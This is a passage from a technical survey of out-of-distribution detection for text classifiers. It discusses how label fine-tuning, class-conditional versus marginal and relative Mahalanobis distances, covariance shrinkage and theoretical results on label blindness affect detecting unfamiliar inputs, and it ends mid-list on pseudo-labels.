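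Detection can get worse even as out-of-distribution text moves further, on average, from the training data. When Uppaal and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts with cross-entropy, the average angle between those posts and the sentence pairs of RTE grew from 26.6 degrees after the first pass to 29.7 after the tenth. Over the same period, AUROC with Mahalanobis distance fell from 96.1% to 94.5%, meaning the detector ranked more of the RTE text wrongly.

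### Stopping early or freezing the encoder

Since detection gets worse with further training, Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. Their main example uses newsgroup posts as ID and RTE as OOD, and trains the model on masked words before training it on labels. AUROC fell from 95.5% after one labelled pass to 91.9% after ten. The table also includes two runs with cross-entropy alone. All figures are percentages and again use Mahalanobis distance.

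| ID and OOD texts | Training | Labelled passes | Classification accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | masked words, then labels | 1 | 80.7 | 95.5 | 23.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | masked words, then labels | 10 | 86.1 | 91.9 | 35.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | labels only | 1 | 79.1 | 96.1 | 22.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | labels only | 10 | 85.8 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | labels only | 1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 25.4 |
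| IMDB, SST-2 | labels only | 10 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 61.8 |

The case for early stopping is strongest on IMDB, where nine extra passes raised accuracy by 0.1 points and FPR95 by 36 points. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one pass lowers accuracy by about six points and prevents only a small part of the rise in FPR95, which is 0% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with labels only raises it to 22.1% in the first pass and by another 6.4 points in the next nine. Developers who choose the stopping point by classification accuracy would tend to train for too long, because accuracy keeps improving while detection gets worse.

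Freezing the encoder and training only the classification head avoids the harm to detection completely, but it makes the classifier less accurate. On 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 passes with a frozen encoder, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. The features that distinguish text from another domain are not enough, at least for a simple output layer, to tell 20 discussion groups apart.

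### Restoring the missing features in image classifiers

A better test of the cause would keep the labels, restore the features not needed to predict them, and check whether detection recovers. Image researchers have come closest. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) first found the same trade-off in datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. On average, a kNN detector with a frozen pre-trained encoder had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images of another kind and 79.7% on unseen classes of the same kind. With a network fine-tuned on labels, the figures were 25.8% and 64.4%. The researchers argue from information theory that labelled training discards features shared by all classes, but acknowledge they don't measure the lost information directly.

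In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues add a second task to ordinary labelled training:

- A frozen encoder, the teacher, turns each training image into a vector. The teacher is DINOv2, which learned from a wide range of images without labels.
- The program removes from this vector the directions that separate the class means. The remainder describes what the labels ignore, such as texture and style.
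- The network being trained has to predict this remainder as well as the class. After training, developers discard the teacher.

Their definition of FPR95 swaps the roles of ID and OOD. Across eight datasets, the extra task lowered FPR95 from 25.6% to 13.9% on images of another kind, using Mahalanobis distance and a ResNet-50 network. On unseen classes, FPR95 fell from 70.1% to 59.1%. Training on labels therefore doesn't have to hide a change of domain if something else in the training preserves the other features.

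The DINOv2 results count against a simple account in which fine-tuning erases features and the extra task restores them. When the network being fine-tuned was DINOv2, which starts with those features, the extra task lowered FPR95 only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher of the same design has little to add, but if fine-tuning had erased the features, the teacher should have helped restore them. Some of ResNet-50's improvement may come from learning new features from a stronger model.

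The degree of collapse also predicts detection poorly. Yang and colleagues measure collapse by effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation between images. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank after labelled training was close to the number of classes, so little information beyond class remained prominent. A dataset of rock photographs collapsed far less, with an effective rank about 62 times its number of classes, but detection was worse for it than for kidney tissue, one of the collapsed datasets. In the 2025 experiments with Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 on other kinds of image was 44.2% for rocks and 3.8% for kidney tissue. The rock dataset's small size and odd images may explain its poor result.

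### Does neural collapse make detection worse?

In neural collapse, which researchers first observed late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible. If the collapse were complete, the features would no longer reflect differences in length or style within a class. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to transformers.

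Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that collapse improved detection. They trained image networks on 100 varied classes and compared layers with different degrees of collapse. In one network, a strongly collapsed layer had a lower FPR95 than a less collapsed layer (65.1% against 87.6%). But the collapsed layer was much worse for learning to classify other datasets, with an error of 66.4% against 41.9%.

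These findings are compatible with fine-tuning harming text detectors. Harun and colleagues define OOD images as those from classes outside the training set, and tight clusters leave clear gaps for such images. Their experiments don't test known classes from a new source, where fine-tuning harms text detectors most. The poor transfer to other datasets also fits the idea that a collapsed layer loses features that aren't needed to separate the training classes.

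Tight clusters are not sufficient even for detecting new classes. Harun and colleagues also tried a version with one added layer instead of two. By their main measure, its classes were slightly tighter, but its FPR95 was 87.4%.

Fine-tuned text encoders may not reach full collapse. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, newsgroup posts still lay about 14 degrees from their class centres on average after ten epochs of cross-entropy training. Most of the rise in FPR95 on RTE came in the first epoch, when the classes were even more spread out.

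## Do labels matter in the score once the encoder is fixed?

A method can use labels to train the encoder, to compute the OOD score from its representations, or both. Papers often change both at once, so to isolate what labels add to the score, we have to compare scores with and without labels on the same encoder. The table makes this comparison using the AUROC figures of Uppaal and colleagues for unseen News Category classes. The fine-tuned encoder is the one trained with the supervised contrastive loss.

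| Encoder | kNN score, no labels | Mahalanobis score, class means |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 81.6% (label-blind) | 55.0% (label-aware) |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 92.5% (label-aware) | 87.7% (label-aware) |

Only the kNN score on the pre-trained encoder is label-blind, although Uppaal and colleagues call both detectors in that row "zero-shot".

Labels seem to make the score worse here, especially on the pre-trained encoder, but the two scores also differ in other ways. The kNN score scales every vector to length 1 and measures the distance to a single stored text. The Mahalanobis score summarises each class by its mean and rescales distances by the covariance.

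On film reviews, the order is reversed. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, the pre-trained encoder had an FPR95 of 21.0% with kNN and 0.4% with Mahalanobis distance. Labels probably don't explain Mahalanobis distance's advantage either, because the centres of the positive and negative reviews were only 0.6 degrees apart, while a review lay about 6 degrees from the centre of its own class. A fairer test of the labels would remove them and keep the rest of the formula.

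### The same formula with and without class means

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance is the label-aware score described earlier, with class means μ_c and within-class covariance S:

d_class(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The marginal Mahalanobis distance uses μ, the mean of all ID texts, and Σ, their covariance around that single mean:

d_marg(x) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This score needs no labels. Xu and colleagues computed it for every layer of BERT, and *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a version that first averages a text's token vectors.

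The two covariances satisfy Σ = S + B, where B measures how widely the class means are spread around μ. Labels can change this kind of score only if the class means differ, because otherwise B is zero and the two scores are identical for every text.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts one score from the other:

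d_rel(x) = d_class(x) − d_marg(x)

Suppose the bank has two intents, balance and transfer, and the encoder produces two features. The four balance texts lie at (−4, −1), (−4, 1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1), and the four transfer texts at (2, −1), (2, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 1). The class means are (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so S is the identity matrix. Around the overall mean of (0, 0), the first feature has a variance of 10, because each class mean is 3 away from the overall mean, which adds 3² = 9.

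A new transfer request at (3, 1) has a squared class-conditional distance of 0² + 1² = 1 and a squared marginal distance of 3²/10 + 1² = 1.9. The table adds two other messages and the other two scores, with k = 2 for kNN.

| New message | Class-conditional | Marginal | Relative | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), among the transfer texts | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 | 2.2 |
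| (3, 4), unusual on the second feature | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 | 3.2 |

As in the earlier example with a single feature, kNN detects the gap at the midpoint, but the marginal distance scores the midpoint as the most typical place for a banking message. The class-conditional distance avoids this mistake because it uses the labels to locate the two groups. According to *Rainproof* (2022), text classification reduces this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class.

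The remedy works only if the labels match the groups. If the developers had given all eight texts the label "account", the class-conditional distance would have been the same as the marginal one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) illustrates a similar failure with images. When labels don't match the true groups, an anomaly can fall inside the ellipses fitted to the in-distribution data, though kNN may still detect it.

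Coarse labels may do less harm when the encoder is also trained on them, because training can pull the merged groups together. Podolskiy and colleagues merged ROSTD's 12 intents into 3 and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the merged labels. The class-conditional distance then had an FPR95 of 0.7%, compared with 1.0% for the original labels.

### Why one mean can be enough

In practice, the marginal distance often works much better than the example suggests. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested it on a network trained to sort CIFAR-10's small photographs into ten classes. With pictures of house numbers as the OOD data, the marginal and class-conditional distances both had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.3% for plain Euclidean distance from the mean.

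To find out where this performance came from, they divided the distance into separate directions. If λ_i is the variance of the ID data along direction i, and y_i is how far an input lies from the mean in that direction, the squared distance is

d = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

A partial Mahalanobis distance adds up only some of these terms. With the class-conditional version, the nine directions of highest variance gave an AUROC of 88.1%, and the other 503 gave 94.1%. A classifier that used only the top nine directions classified 94.1% of images correctly, as good as with all 512, but one that used only the other 503 got 20.5% right. Most of the evidence for detection therefore came from directions that hardly matter for classification.

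Class means may have made so little difference because ten of them can differ from one another in at most nine directions. In all other directions the means are the same, so the two scores agree there.

We can add a third feature to the banking example, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 in both classes. An OOD message at (0, 0, 1) is still midway between the classes, but the new feature adds 1²/0.01 = 100 to both scores. This makes the class-conditional distance 109 and the marginal distance 100, so both detect the message easily.

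In Kamoi and Kobayashi's other results, the gap between the two scores depended on which data they used to tune the detectors. When they tuned on examples of the same OOD data used for testing, the scores were within 0.8 points of each other on all 18 pairs of datasets. When they tuned on one OOD dataset and tested on another, there were large gaps in both directions. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the marginal distance had the higher AUROC for one network trained on CIFAR-100 (76.7% against 43.4%) but the lower AUROC for another network trained on CIFAR-10 (93.0% against 98.4%).

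The marginal distance can also fail when OOD inputs closely resemble ID ones. Ren and colleagues used photographs from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and photographs of similar objects from the different classes of CIFAR-10 as OOD. The marginal distance had an AUROC of 52.9%, close to chance, while the class-conditional distance reached 74.9%. This time the high-variance directions were the useful ones. A partial distance performed best with the top 76 directions, at 79.7%, and adding more made it worse. This may be because pictures of similar objects differ mainly along the directions that separate the classes, whereas house numbers differ from the ID photographs in ways that those photographs hardly vary.

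For text, Podolskiy and colleagues compared the class-conditional, marginal and partial distances on a RoBERTa fine-tuned with labels. The class-conditional distance had an AUROC of 98.4% on CLINC150, 99.8% on ROSTD and 97.6% on SNIPS. They report little difference between the Mahalanobis variants, all of which did far better than Euclidean distance. But they chart this comparison without giving exact values, so small differences are hard to judge. Results on SNIPS also depend heavily on which intents are held out. The class-conditional distance's FPR95 there averaged 11.2%, with a spread of 10.5 points.

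The similar performance on CLINC150 is surprising at first because fine-tuning puts the 150 class means roughly at right angles, with plenty of empty space between them. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute it to the number of directions that ID texts occupy. After fine-tuning, these texts lie close to their class means, so about 150 of the encoder's 768 directions are enough to describe them. OOD texts vary more in the remaining directions, and because ID texts hardly vary there, even a small departure produces a large Mahalanobis distance. Neither the pre-trained RoBERTa nor a convolutional network trained on the same labels showed this pattern.

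A marginal distance computed on such an encoder still depends on labels, even though its formula contains none, because labelled training confined the ID texts to those 150 directions. The result suggests that a bank that has already fine-tuned its encoder on labels may not need them again in the score. It doesn't show whether the bank could have done without labels altogether.

### Subtracting what the classes share

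On a pre-trained encoder, using labels in the score can make a large difference. Ren and colleagues tested BERT on CLINC150 before and after fine-tuning and reported these AUROC figures:

| BERT encoder | Class-conditional | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 97.9% | 97.6% |

Class means alone seem to add little before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues reached 76.7% on the same dataset without labels by combining marginal distances from all 12 layers of BERT. The comparison is only rough because they used several layers.

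Subtracting the marginal distance, however, raised AUROC by 16.5 points without changing the encoder. That is about three-quarters of the gain that fine-tuning gave the class-conditional distance. This is an easy improvement for a developer who has labels but can't fine-tune the model. It also means the class-conditional distance alone can greatly understate how much label information a pre-trained encoder makes available.

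Ren and colleagues explain the gain with a simulation. Each input has 1,024 features, but only the first distinguishes ID from OOD. On that feature, the two ID classes are centred at −1 and 1, the OOD inputs at −3 and 3, and the standard deviation is 0.25. A typical OOD input is therefore 8 standard deviations from the centre of the nearest class, which adds about 8² = 64 to its squared distance.

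The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for every input. Together they add about 1,023 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 45 between inputs. This variation hides much of the difference of 64, and AUROC was only 83.1%. The relative distance reached 100% because the shared features contribute almost equally to the class-conditional and marginal distances, so subtracting one from the other nearly cancels their contribution.

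Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with labels already suppresses the features that don't help to separate ID from OOD inputs. The relative distance would then have less to remove, which would explain why it no longer helped on CLINC150 after fine-tuning.

Results on images fit this explanation. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that the relative distance helped most in encoders pre-trained but not fine-tuned on the ID images. Across 12 encoders trained on those images, the class-conditional and relative distances both had an average FPR95 of 37.2%. The choice of encoder mattered much more, since FPR95 with the class-conditional distance ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%.

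Subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In the two-feature banking example, if x₁ is the first feature, the relative distance simplifies to

d_rel = (|x₁| − 3)² − x₁²/10

The relative distance doesn't depend on the second feature, so a message at (3, 4) gets the same score as an ordinary transfer request at (3, 1). The other three scores rank the message at (3, 4) as the most unusual in the table. If the second feature is length, the relative distance can't distinguish a long email about a transfer from a short chat message about one.

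The relative distance may therefore improve detection of new classes and worsen detection of background shifts, as fine-tuning the encoder does. Ren and colleagues focused on OOD inputs that resemble the ID data, so their experiments don't show how large the second effect is for text.

### When labelled texts are scarce

A class-conditional score needs labelled texts to estimate the class means, but much of the difficulty with small datasets comes from estimating the covariance. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on five texts from each of ROSTD's 12 intents. The embeddings of these 60 texts can vary in at most 59 of 768 directions, so they give no estimate of the variance in the rest.

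With the covariance estimated from those 60 texts, the detector had an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 75.4%. Talur and colleagues then kept the same encoder but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 training texts. AUROC rose to 98.9% and FPR95 fell to 4.9%. Most of the AUROC gain came with the first 400 texts.

Their covariance formula uses a single overall mean, so the additional texts don't need labels. A bank with 60 labelled messages and a log of several thousand unlabelled ones could train the encoder on the labelled messages and estimate the covariance from the log.

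A new assistant may have no such log. Talur and colleagues therefore also tried shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that gives every direction the same variance:

Σ_new = (1 − α)Σ + α v I

Here, v is the average variance per feature, I is the identity matrix, and α is 0.1. Shrinkage gives every direction some variance, so the matrix has an inverse. In the main comparison on ROSTD, it raised AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4%. The maximum softmax probability reached 92.1%, so the more elaborate score beat it only with shrinkage.

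Shrinkage matters less when there are many intents. With five texts for each of CLINC150's 150 intents (750 in total), it raised AUROC only from 94.3% to 94.8%, and with ten per intent it made no difference. The marginal distance has a further advantage when data is limited, because it requires estimating one mean instead of 150. When Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the training data on CLINC150, performance fell less with the marginal distance than with the class-conditional distance.

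## What does theory say about when labels are needed?

Two theoretical studies examine when a detector can do without class labels. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, conclude that labels help most when OOD data lie close to ID data. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that training without labels can leave an encoder with no information about the classes. The experiments in both studies use images, but the arguments also apply to text.

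### Labels as links in a graph

Du and colleagues model the ID data as a graph. Each point is an altered version of a training example, such as a cropped photograph or, for text, a message with a few words missing. Links between points have weights that measure similarity. Let T(x | x̄) be the probability that altering the original x̄ produces x, and let E denote an average over originals. Without labels, the weight between x and x′ is the probability of getting both by altering one random original twice:

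w_u(x, x′) = E_x̄ [ T(x | x̄) T(x′ | x̄) ]

Labels add a second term, which alters two originals x̄ and x̄′ from the same class i:

w_l(x, x′) = φ_u w_u(x, x′) + φ_l Σ_i E_{x̄, x̄′ in class i} [ T(x | x̄) T(x′ | x̄′) ]

The constants φ_u and φ_l set the importance of the two terms.

Suppose the bank has four messages, two about lost cards and two about balances, and each has two equally likely altered versions. Without labels, the weight between two versions of the same message is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, and the weight between versions of different messages is 0, even if they have the same intent. With labels and φ_u = φ_l = 1, the weight between versions of the two lost-card messages rises to 1/16, and the weight between versions of the same message rises to 1/8. The weight between versions of messages with different intents is still 0.

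Du and colleagues turn the graph into representations by rescaling the weights so that heavily linked points do not dominate, then taking the k leading eigenvectors of the rescaled matrix. Each eigenvector contains one number for each point, and strongly linked points have similar numbers. A point's k numbers form its representation. A neural network trained with a suitable contrastive loss learns the same representation, so in practice nobody has to build the graph.

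This training uses no OOD points. Du and colleagues place each OOD point afterwards, according to its similarity to the ID points, so an OOD message that resembles messages about lost cards ends up near those messages.

### When labels help most

Du and colleagues measure detection with a linear probe trained to separate ID from OOD representations. Its error is hard to analyse directly, so they work with an upper bound on it, R̄. The benefit of labels is the amount by which this upper bound falls:

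G = R̄(without labels) − R̄(with labels)

With N ID points and M OOD points, their simplified theorem gives a minimum for this benefit:

G ≥ (C φ_l / (N + M)) · [ 1 + ‖A_OI‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²) ] · ‖q‖²

Here C is a positive constant, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A holds the rescaled label-free weights among ID points, A_OI holds those between OOD and ID points, and q describes how strongly each ID point is connected to the labelled examples of each class. The guaranteed benefit is larger when:

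- OOD points lie close to ID points, so that ‖A_OI‖² is large;
- ID points have few or weak links without labels, so that ‖A‖² is small;
- ID points have strong connections to the labelled examples, so that ‖q‖² is large.

Du and colleagues illustrate the first condition with cats. If the ID classes are two breeds, labels help a detector recognise a third breed as OOD, but a dog is different enough to detect without them. Similarly, labels should help the bank's assistant more with a question about mortgages than with a poem. In a simulation with three ID classes, labels cut the probe's error from 9% to zero for nearby OOD points. The error for distant points was zero with or without labels.

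The proof treats labels as a small change to the label-free graph. It calculates how the eigenvectors start to shift as φ_l rises from zero, and how quickly R̄ falls as a result. The calculation may not hold for larger values of φ_l. The change is not small in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the settings give the label links five times the total weight of the label-free links.

One step of the proof also looks wrong. It assumes that the trace of a product of two matrices (the sum of the product's diagonal entries) is at least the product of their traces. This fails for two 2×2 identity matrices, where the trace of the product is 2 and the product of the traces is 4. Du and colleagues don't explain why the step would hold for their matrices. The formula did track the measured benefit, G, in their simulation. It gave a minimum of 0.07 against an actual G of 0.09 in the case that best matched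 the main example, and 0.56 against 0.61 when OOD points were closest.

Even if the theorem is correct, it compares upper bounds on the error instead of actual errors. If the error is 5% without labels and 8% with them, but the upper bounds are 30% and 10%, G would indicate that labels help although they made detection worse. The expression in square brackets is also always positive, because ‖A‖² is always less than 2N². The theorem therefore predicts that labels always help to some degree, which the experiments contradict.

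### Testing the prediction on images

Du and colleagues trained one image network with labels and one without, using CIFAR-100 as ID. They trained the linear probe on 75% of each OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are similar to those in CIFAR-100, labels raised AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%. On SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers, labels raised it only from 99.96% to 99.97%.

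These results agree with the theory, but they are a weak test of it. Labels could not have helped much on SVHN, where AUROC was almost perfect without them. The probe was also trained on examples of the OOD data, which developers usually don't have.

When a second version trained the probe on a separate collection of random images, labels raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points. But they lowered FPR95 by only 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, from 94.5% to 91.1%, compared with 12 points on cropped scene photographs from LSUN, which Du and colleagues count as distant.

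The kNN score needs no OOD examples, so it is closer to a real detector. The table gives its AUROC in percent, again with CIFAR-100 as ID.

| OOD images | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, resized | 57.9 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| Textures | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Places365 scenes | 70.7 | 85.3 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 75.5 | 83.2 |
| SVHN | 93.9 | 86.3 |

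Only CIFAR-10 counts as close to the ID data, but labels helped more on two of the distant datasets than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, labels made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 27.3% to 55.4%.

Labels generally helped most where the label-free network did worst. This fits the theory better if "close" means close in the label-free representation, not similar to a human eye. The text experiments followed the same pattern. Labels helped with new classes that the pre-trained encoder could hardly detect, and made detection worse on film reviews, which the encoder already detected almost perfectly. Part of the pattern may reflect how much room there was for improvement.

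### When training without labels misses the classes

The proof by Du and colleagues assumes that the label-free representation captures which points belong to which class. Yang, Yu and Desell study what happens if it doesn't, and call the resulting failure label blindness. A label-blind detector is one that uses no labels, and it may or may not have this failure.

Suppose the developers of a website want to accept positive and negative reviews and flag neutral ones. Half of the reviews of each kind are about films and half about restaurants, so topic and sentiment are independent. The developers train an encoder without labels on a task that requires knowing only the topic, such as predicting missing nouns ("actor" or "waiter").

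Yang, Yu and Desell assume that training minimises the information bottleneck loss:

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y_s)

Here x is the text, z is its representation and y_s is the answer to the training task. I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero if they are independent. The first term penalises the encoder for keeping information, and the second rewards it for keeping information that helps with the task.

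In the training reviews, topic and sentiment each carry one bit of information because each has two equally common values. The table gives the loss for three representations when β = 2 and the task depends only on the topic.

| What the encoder keeps | Bits kept | Bits useful for the task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sentiment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Topic and sentiment | 2 | 1 | 0 |

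The best encoder keeps only the topic. If it also keeps only the topic of neutral reviews, a neutral film review gets the same representation as a positive one, and no score based on that representation can separate them, so AUROC is 50% and FPR95 is 95%.

The theorem makes this argument general. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ alone determines the answer to the training task. Then any representation z that keeps everything needed for the task and minimises L satisfies

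I(x₂; z) = 0

In the proof, as in the table, every representation that keeps the information the task needs gets the same reward, so the smallest one is best. A representation of x₂ alone fails the task, and one that adds part of x₂ to x₁ is larger than necessary. Yang, Yu and Desell also prove that restricting the training data to certain classes doesn't help if the classes depend only on x₂, because the restriction then gives no information about x₁.

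So no single label-free task suits every choice of classes. If the website instead had to accept film and restaurant reviews and flag everything else, an encoder that keeps information about the topic might work well.

However, detection is certain to fail only if we assume that the encoder also ignores sentiment in OOD texts, which are unlike any it has seen. The loss depends only on ID texts, so it doesn't determine what the encoder does with neutral reviews. An encoder could ignore sentiment in positive and negative reviews but map every neutral review to a separate point, and its loss would be the same.

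### How much information is enough?

Topic and sentiment are rarely fully independent in real reviews. To cover such cases, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for predicting a label y with |Y| possible values from a representation z:

H_b(e) + P(e) log(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

P(e) is the probability of an error, H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing z, and H_b(e) is the uncertainty about whether an error occurs.

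For a detector, the label can be "ID" or "OOD". If both are equally common, H(y) is one bit and the term with |Y| − 1 disappears. With no information about the label, the error rate is 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. A little information about the ID/OOD distinction is not enough for reliable detection. More information makes a low error rate possible, but a detector can still use it badly.

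The inequality can also show that an encoder's representation contains information about the classes. Uppaal and colleagues used a frozen RoBERTa encoder to classify newsgroup posts into 20 groups with about 61% accuracy. If the groups are equally common, the representation must contain at least 1.7 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the group.

Complete label blindness seems unlikely in text encoders trained to predict hidden words. Those words include "excellent" and "awful", so representing sentiment helps the encoder predict them. Finer distinctions may be more easily lost. In CLINC150, sending a text to a contact is in scope but creating a contact isn't, and an encoder could predict most of the words in both requests without clearly representing that difference.

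### Holding out classes from the same source

Yang, Yu and Desell argue that common benchmarks can hide label blindness because their ID and OOD images come from different datasets, so a detector can succeed by using differences unrelated to the classes. For their "adjacent" benchmark, they instead pick 25% of a dataset's classes at random as OOD and train on the other 75%, repeating this with three random splits.

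The main datasets contain faces showing one of seven expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. The table compares a classifier trained on labels to two label-free methods. SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, and rotation training teaches it to recognise how far an image has been turned. All figures are average AUROC in percent.

| Training and score | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
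|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, maximum softmax probability | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, kNN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance to one mean | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation, kNN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |

On faces and cars, the label-free methods perform close to chance. This fits the theory, since a network can match two copies of a face without recognising its expression, or tell which way up a car is without identifying the car's model.

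SimCLR does much better on CIFAR-10, where the classes include aeroplanes and dogs. Its average is 7.7 points below the classifier's, but both methods' results vary so much between splits that the gap is uncertain. Performance also depends on the OOD images. When Yang, Yu and Desell trained SimCLR on faces and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its AUROC with kNN was 99.7%.

Labels don't solve the problem either. On faces, the classifier still has an FPR95 of 88.2%, compared with 95.0% for SimCLR and kNN.

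The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the classifier uses a softmax score and the label-free networks use distances. Yang, Yu and Desell also chose the best version of each label-free network with a kNN classifier, which needs class labels, so the results for SimCLR and rotation may be slightly better than they would be without any labels.

The experiments also don't measure mutual information. An AUROC near 50% could mean that the representation lacks the relevant information or that the score doesn't use it. Probing the SimCLR representations for facial expressions would help distinguish these explanations.

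Pre-training can provide class information without labelled ID data. Yang, Yu and Desell tested CLIPN, a model trained on captioned images. Its best version reached an AUROC of 84.9% on food and 81.1% on cars, higher than the classifier trained with labels. On faces, no version exceeded 58.7%. Captions in the pre-training data often name dishes and car models, but many images with "angry" in the caption show no face. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of pre-training, which limits what we can predict from it about pre-trained text encoders.

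### Why neither theory predicts harm from labels

Both theories help to explain why labels improve the detection of new classes, but neither predicts that labels can make a detector worse at recognising known classes from a new source, as happened in the text experiments.

For Du and colleagues, one reason is that their training comparison differs from the one in the text studies. They train both networks on the same ID images, and the loss with labels keeps the label-free terms. The text studies compare a pre-trained encoder not trained on the ID texts with one fine-tuned on labels, usually with cross-entropy, which has no label-free term.

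To see why that term matters, suppose that each intent in the four banking messages has one short message and one long one. One leading eigenvector then separates the two intents, while others separate short from long messages within an intent. The table gives the eigenvalues for three choices of φ_u and φ_l.

| Links in the graph | φ_u | φ_l | Eigenvalue for intent | Eigenvalue for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
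| Label-free only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both kinds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Labels only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The representation scales each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue. Relative to differences in intent, differences in length shrink to 58% of their original size with both kinds of link and disappear with label links only. This follows from Du and colleagues' definitions, although they don't draw the conclusion themselves.

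A linear probe trained on OOD examples can make up for the shrinkage by giving length more weight, but a kNN score can't. This may be why labels made SVHN detection worse with kNN but not with the probe. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy is closest to the case in the last row, although it starts from a pre-trained encoder and may stop long before differences in length disappear.

Yang, Yu and Desell's theorem applies to any training task, including predicting the class label, so training on labels can also make detection fail. If the website trains its encoder on sentiment labels, the best representation keeps sentiment and drops the topic. A positive book review then looks the same as a positive film review, so the encoder cannot be used to detect this background shift.

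Yang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for images in *Domain Feature Collapse*. If all the training images come from one domain, and the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class, the best representation contains no information about the domain features. They give the example of a classifier that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his colour.

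Applying this result to text is an inference, and it has the same gap as the original theorem. The loss is computed only on texts from the training source, so it doesn't determine how the encoder encodes texts from other sources. Yang and colleagues also accept that networks may not compress information fully in practice.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues describe the harm geometrically. Labelled training concentrates the ID features in the few directions that separate the classes. Let τ² be a limit on the average squared length of the features outside those directions, for both ID and OOD inputs, and let ε measure how much ID and OOD features differ within them. The distributions of kNN scores for ID and OOD inputs then differ by at most

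ε + 4τ²

The difference here is the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0.05 and τ² is 0.01, this difference is at most 0.09. The detector can then hardly separate ID from OOD inputs unless ID scores vary very little. Yang and colleagues derive similar limits for softmax and energy scores, and argue that Mahalanobis distance fails too if OOD features also stay close to the class directions.

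That condition doesn't always hold. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Podolskiy and colleagues, OOD requests varied more than ID requests outside the class directions. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their image networks. In 28 of 30 splits for the six datasets with the strongest collapse, OOD features had a larger share of their length outside the class directions than ID features did.

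The bound explains how training with labels can make data from a new source harder to detect, but researchers have to measure ε and τ² to know whether it applies to a given encoder. Measuring them for SST-2 and IMDB reviews before and after fine-tuning would directly test whether this effect causes detection failures on text.

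## Can pseudo-labels replace class labels, and can the two kinds of detector be combined?

Developers who have no class labels can have an algorithm produce substitutes. A pseudo-label is a class that an algorithm such as clustering assigns to a text in place of a human label. For the bank's log of 10,000 unsorted messages, the method has four steps:

- A pre-trained encoder turns each message into a vector.
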